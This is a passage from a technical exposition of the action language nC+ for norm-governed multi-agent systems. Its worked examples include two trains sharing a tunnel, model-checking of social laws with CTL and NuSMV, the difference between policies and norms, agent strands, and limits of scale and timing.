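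This norm has to apply to transitions, because norms on states do not determine what an agent ought to do now. The colour of a state is fixed for the whole model. "G ought to be the case" does not follow from "it ought to be that if F, then G" and the fact that F holds. A similar inference does work for transitions. If a norm requires an act of type φ wherever F holds, and F holds now, then an act of type φ is obligatory now.

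The 2023 framework returns to two colours for states, so the problem of the secret returns as well. The recovery rule cannot solve it, because nobody can make b forget. But the modal language offers a different solution:

□(¬Kc → [→](1:Kc → red_t))

Under this norm, any transition in which c learns the secret is red, no matter who else already knows it or how c finds out. A norm of the same form would forbid c from leaving one man to be alone with the other, which the graded system allows.

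Instead of a default, Kulicki and colleagues use what they call the most permissive colouring, which satisfies all the norms with as little red as possible. Exactly one such colouring exists if the conditions F and φ do not mention colours. They are also working on norms with exceptions and a priority order for resolving conflicts, and a set of such norms may have several most permissive colourings.

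## Two trains and a tunnel: checking whether the rules work

A designer of norms wants to know whether they achieve their purpose when everyone obeys them, and what can happen when someone does not. Sergot shows how to test this with two trains that share a tunnel. Wiebe van der Hoek, Michael Wooldridge and their colleagues had already used the example to study "social laws", rules meant to let independent agents share an environment, but Sergot is interested in trains that may break such rules.

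Train a runs clockwise round a double track and train b runs anti-clockwise. Inside the tunnel the two tracks become one. Each train is at W (the west end of the tunnel), at t (in the tunnel) or at E (the east end), and at each step it either goes or stays. The law that takes train a into the tunnel is

```
a=go causes loc(a)=t if loc(a)=W
```

Two more laws of this form take it out at E and then round the track to W. Three similar laws take b from E through the tunnel to W and round to E again. Locations are inertial. If both trains are in the tunnel, they have collided and neither can move again. The system therefore has nine states and 33 transitions, four from each of the eight states without a collision and one from the collision state to itself.

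Sergot then adds two social laws, in which *enter(a)* means that a goes from W and *enter(b)* means that b goes from E:

```
not-permitted enter(a) if loc(b) ≠ W
not-permitted enter(b) if loc(a) ≠ E
```

Train b comes out of the tunnel at W, so a may enter only when b is at W. Likewise, b may enter only when a is at E. Sergot paraphrases this to mean that no train may enter unless the other has just emerged, although the laws do not depend on how long the other train has been standing there.

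A collision can follow in one step from only three of the other states:

| Position of a | Position of b | Step that causes the collision | Who breaks a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | E | Both enter | Both trains |
| W | t | a enters while b stays | a |
| t | E | b enters while a stays | b |

All three steps are red. The laws also forbid four steps that do not end in a collision, such as train a entering alone while train b waits at E. The other 26 transitions are green.

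### Computing the colours

With nine states, one can check the colours by eye. For larger systems, Sergot adds two variables to the causal theory, *status* for the colour of a state and *trans* for the colour of a transition. The laws "not-permitted F if G" and "not-permitted α if ψ", the defaults and the green-green-green constraint become these rules:

```
status[i]=red    ⇐  F[i] ∧ G[i]
status[i]=green  ⇐  status[i]=green
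trans[i]=red     ⇐  α[i] ∧ ψ[i]
trans[i]=green   ⇐  trans[i]=green
trans[i]=red     ⇐  status[i]=green ∧ status[i+1]=red
```

The rules for green make it the default. They look circular because they let a green state or transition count as the cause of its own colour, so it needs no other cause. Red needs a cause from one of the other rules, and when there is one, green would conflict with it, so only red is possible.

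The last rule, the constraint, never applies to the trains because no law forbids any state. All nine states, including the collision, are therefore green.

C+ can express all of these rules except the last, whose condition concerns a later time (i+1) than its conclusion (i). The creators of C+ deliberately excluded such rules, because they conflict with the language's strong reading of "causes". The nearest C+ law is

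```
⊥ if status=red after trans=green ∧ status=green
```

Under this law, a transition from a green state to a red one can't be green, but nothing causes it to be red. In the bank example, withdrawing 20 euro from a balance of 10 could then have neither colour, so the transition would disappear from the model and the overdraft would be impossible instead of forbidden.

Causal theories do not restrict the order of times in this way. CCalc therefore needs only to include the extra rules when it translates a description, which Sergot and Craven call a very simple modification. They also encode the better-red-worse constraint of graded systems, with this rule for each named norm n:

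```
trans[i]=red  ⇐  viol(n)[i+1] ∧ ¬viol(n)[i] ∧ ¬q[i]
```

Here *viol(n)* means that the state violates n, and *q* means that the step ends at least one violation. A step is therefore red if it starts a violation and ends none. This is the same as enlarging the violation set, so the program never has to compare whole sets.

Designers can also use *status* and *trans* in their own laws. For instance, "trans=red causes alarm" would make every forbidden step set off an alarm.

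### Safe trains that never move

The first check on the social laws uses the propositional formula that CCalc derives from the description for a single step. One adds the claim

¬collision[0] ∧ trans[0]=green ∧ collision[1]

and asks the solver for a model. It finds none, so no permitted step leads from a state without a collision to a collision. This also settles the matter for journeys of any length, since the result applies to each step in turn. The claim has to include ¬collision[0] because wrecked trains that stay where they are make a green transition from one collision state to itself.

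The second check uses CTL (computation tree logic), a temporal logic for statements about some or all possible futures of a state. AX φ means that φ holds at the next state on every path. The same property becomes

¬collision ∧ trans=green → AX ¬collision

Standard CTL describes states, so to handle *trans*, which describes a transition, Sergot evaluates each formula on a state together with the label of the transition that leaves it.

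CTL can also describe the more distant future. EF collision means that a collision eventually occurs on at least one path. The formula is true in every state, because from any position the trains can travel to opposite ends of the tunnel and then both enter. Every path from a collision-free state to a collision contains a red step, and these paths exist because the model keeps the red steps. If the designer disabled them in the software, EF collision would be true only in states where there is a collision.

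Sergot verifies a third formula, EX trans=green, which he reads as meaning that there is always a permitted action for both trains. However, that action may be to wait. Suppose a is at W and b is at E. Train a is not permitted to enter the tunnel because b is not at W, and b is not permitted to enter because a is not at E. The only green transition is the one in which both trains stay where they are, so if they follow the rules, they will never move.

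Sergot doesn't discuss this standstill, but it follows directly from his laws, and the trains can reach it without breaking any. If a has come out at E and b is at W, both may go on round the track, and one step later they are stuck. They can also avoid it. Starting with both at W, the following cycle takes each train once round the track in four green steps:

| Step | Train a | Train b |
|---|---|---|
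| 1 | W to t | W to E |
| 2 | t to E | waits at E |
| 3 | E to W | E to t |
| 4 | waits at W | t to W |

The laws therefore guarantee safety but not progress. A designer could discover the problem by checking a stronger formula, EX (trans=green ∧ (a=go ∨ b=go)), which requires that some train be permitted to move. It fails at the standstill. (It also fails after a collision, when neither train can move at all.)

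Less restrictive laws would remove the standstill:

```
not-permitted enter(a) if loc(b)=t
not-permitted enter(b) if loc(a)=t
not-permitted enter(a) ∧ enter(b)
```

The three steps that cause a collision are still red, but either train may now enter alone when they face each other across the tunnel. But whether a may enter depends on what b does at the same moment, so the trains need some way to agree on who goes first.

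Sergot's original laws also assume that a train about to enter the tunnel can observe the other's position. In *Modelling Unreliable and Untrustworthy Agent Behaviour* (2005), he considered versions with more equipment, including one with a semaphore through which the trains communicate their positions. He wanted to verify whether additions such as controllers, communication devices or restrictions on what agents can do make the agents comply.

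### The programs

By 2006 Sergot and Craven had three implementations of nC+. One was the modified CCalc. Another worked in the style of the event calculus. Given a description and a record of the events so far, it computed every past state and what was permitted or obligatory in each. This is useful in disputes about whether somebody was allowed to do something at the time. Craven and Sergot's EC+, which computes in the same style, also has a trace mechanism that works out the reasons for its answers. The third connected nC+ to NuSMV, an existing model checker, which could then verify CTL formulas such as those about the trains.

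They later rebuilt CCalc as iCCalc, which handles nC+ and can pass a transition system to NuSMV. In *Policies, Norms and Actions* (2011), Craven used this freely available software to combine norms with policies. A policy here is a set of rules by which a system allows or refuses each request to act. An agent can perform an action that a norm forbids, but if a policy refuses a request, the action does not happen. Craven writes, "Norms regulate, policies regiment." On the railway, a rule against entering an occupied tunnel would be a norm, and a barrier that closes whenever the tunnel is occupied would implement a policy.

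With both in one model, the designer can ask whether the policies in force ensure that the system satisfies its norms and, if not, why. This addresses the enforcement question that Sergot had separated from permission in 2004.

### Who broke the rule?

The colour of a transition does not show which agent is responsible for it. Suppose the two men, a and b, are in one room of the two-room house with the woman, c, and b walks out. The step is red because it leaves a alone with c, but neither a nor c did anything. Sergot uses a version of this example in *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (2008) and remarks that in some sense the man who left acted wrongly.

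In *Agent strands in the action language nC+*, Craven and Sergot introduced strands, which separate each agent's part in a transition from the other agents' parts. When both trains enter the tunnel from opposite ends, *a=go* belongs to train a's strand and *b=go* to train b's.

Craven and Sergot also distinguish system norms from agent-specific norms. System norms express the designer's view of which states and transitions are acceptable for the system as a whole. Agent-specific norms are meant to guide one agent. Its programmer is supposed to build them into its behaviour or, if the agent makes plans, the agent takes them into account when choosing what to do.

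In the tunnel example, "no collisions" is a natural system norm, and the law about when train a may enter can serve as an agent-specific norm for a. The checks above show that the system norm is met if each train obeys its own norm. The converse does not hold, because a train can enter at the wrong time without causing a collision.

Sergot separates three ways in which an individual agent can fail to comply with a norm: it could not have complied, it did the best it could but failed because of what others did, or it could have complied but did not. Suppose that the people in the house each have a norm against ending a step alone with a person of the opposite sex. When b walks out, a fails to comply although a did nothing wrong, and a could not have left at the same time because only one person can change rooms at each step. If instead a leaves b to join c in the other room, a could have complied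 by staying. Compliance is impossible for a bank customer who is 20 euro overdrawn, can deposit only 10 euro at a time, and has a norm against ending a step with a negative balance.

These distinctions let a designer test assumptions between perfect obedience and none. For instance, the designer can ask what the system will be like if all agents do their best to comply, or if no agent ever makes compliance impossible for another.

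Sergot's 2008 language also has operators for saying that an agent, or a group of agents, brings it about that a transition has some property, such as being red. They resemble an operator for bringing about states of affairs in Ingmar Pörn's 1977 logic. Sergot calls this kind of agency "unwitting" because the logic makes no assumptions about what agents perceive, know or intend. The logic therefore applies to simple devices as well as to people, but it can establish only whose actions were responsible for a breach. Deciding whether to blame the agent would also require facts about what the agent knew and intended.

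### Size and time

The examples of two trains, three people in a house and one bank customer are very small systems. In the 2004 report, Sergot expected the same methods to work on systems of realistic size, within the limits of the model checkers then available. The number of states and transitions grows quickly, though. Ten trains with three positions each have 59,049 joint positions, with about 60 million transitions between them if every train can go or stay.

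A large number of states doesn't necessarily make checking impractical, however. In *Deontic Logic and Artificial Normative Systems* (Goble and Meyer 2006), which also contains Sergot and Craven's paper, Alessio Lomuscio and Bożena Woźna report that model checkers for deontic interpreted systems could handle around 10⁴⁰ states and more. This related formalism also divides states into green and red. The result is encouraging for nC+, but it doesn't show how well a checker would handle an nC+ description of that size.

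The related formalism also gives each agent its own local states. In (C+)++, states are global. Each state gives the positions of all the trains, and no part of it belongs specifically to agent a. Sergot says that global states and transitions lack the structure needed to model large numbers of interacting agents, and he listed local states among the additions he was working on. Strands, which came later, divide the transitions among the agents but not the states.

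C+ also has no measure of time, and its transitions have no explicit duration, so Sergot considers delays and deadlines "awkward at best" to encode. To require a train to leave the tunnel within three steps, the designer would have to add a counter for each train, and even then three steps would not correspond to any particular number of minutes.

The lack of duration affects the collision check too. If a is at W, b is in the tunnel and both go, a enters by the end b leaves by, and the model treats this as a safe exchange of places. On a real track they would meet head-on unless b got out first, but a single transition cannot represent which train moved first. Sergot's social laws happen to make this step red. If the designer had written only "not-permitted collision" and relied on the green-green-green constraint for the rest, the step would be green, and both collision checks would still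 succeed.
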